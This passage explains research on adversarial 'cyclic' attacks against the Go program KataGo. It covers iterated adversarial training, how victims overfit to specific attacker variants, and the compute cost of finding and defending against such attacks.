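Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, called iterated adversarial training. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

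With at least 16 visits per move, each victim usually beat both the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues think this is probably because the victim's training data still included games from every previous round. They hadn't planned to keep those games, and they didn't test the explanation by repeating the experiment with data from fewer past rounds.

The final victim nevertheless lost 59% of games to the ninth attacker at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. This attacker could also beat every earlier victim, including the original network. None of the ten victims had a counter to its version of the cyclic attack, so the final one could not have forgotten one. This is the clearest checkpoint evidence for the third route, although it covers only one variation of the attack, and all the victims came from the same network.

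The ninth attacker descended from the attackers in the earlier rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use the cyclic attack. It found another cyclic attack without playing the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

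Learning these defences may have weakened the final victim's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network beat it in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. But Tseng and colleagues had also switched off many of KataGo's usual training features to simplify the experiment, which may also have weakened it. KataGo's main run kept getting stronger while it learned its own defences, though it used far fewer games for them.

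Some attackers also failed against victims that were still vulnerable. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did badly against victims that used more search, but the ninth attacker beat those victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, much like the exploiters in the re-implementation of AlphaStar.

### The self-play problem on a larger scale

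These rounds resemble self-play with an opponent pool, because each side trains against the other's latest version and the victim keeps learning from older games. They did not produce cycling, since newer victims beat older attackers and newer attackers usually beat older victims. A matrix of these results would look like steady progress, but the final victim still lost to a new attacker from outside the series.

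The rounds again show overfitting to training opponents, on a larger scale. All nine attackers descended from the original one and used cyclic attacks, differing in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the victims had trouble applying what they had learned about one version to the next. They practised against thousands of loops and still didn't learn the general rule that an amateur would use, so a lack of practice with loops can't be the only reason the counter-strategy was missing.

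It is still unknown whether training against more varied attacks would solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might work, because each fixed attack takes little computation to defend against. Wang and colleagues also found that retraining their attacker against a defended network took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. But the attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, even though the newer network had trained for another five months with more attack positions. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier attacker's slow training schedule and bad luck, not to the newer network being easier to exploit.

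The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, or the method behind DeepNash, might discover cyclic attacks automatically and train the system to resist them, but they didn't test either. A single new PSRO network might need as much training as the original attacker to find the cyclic attack, and PSRO would have to train many such networks.
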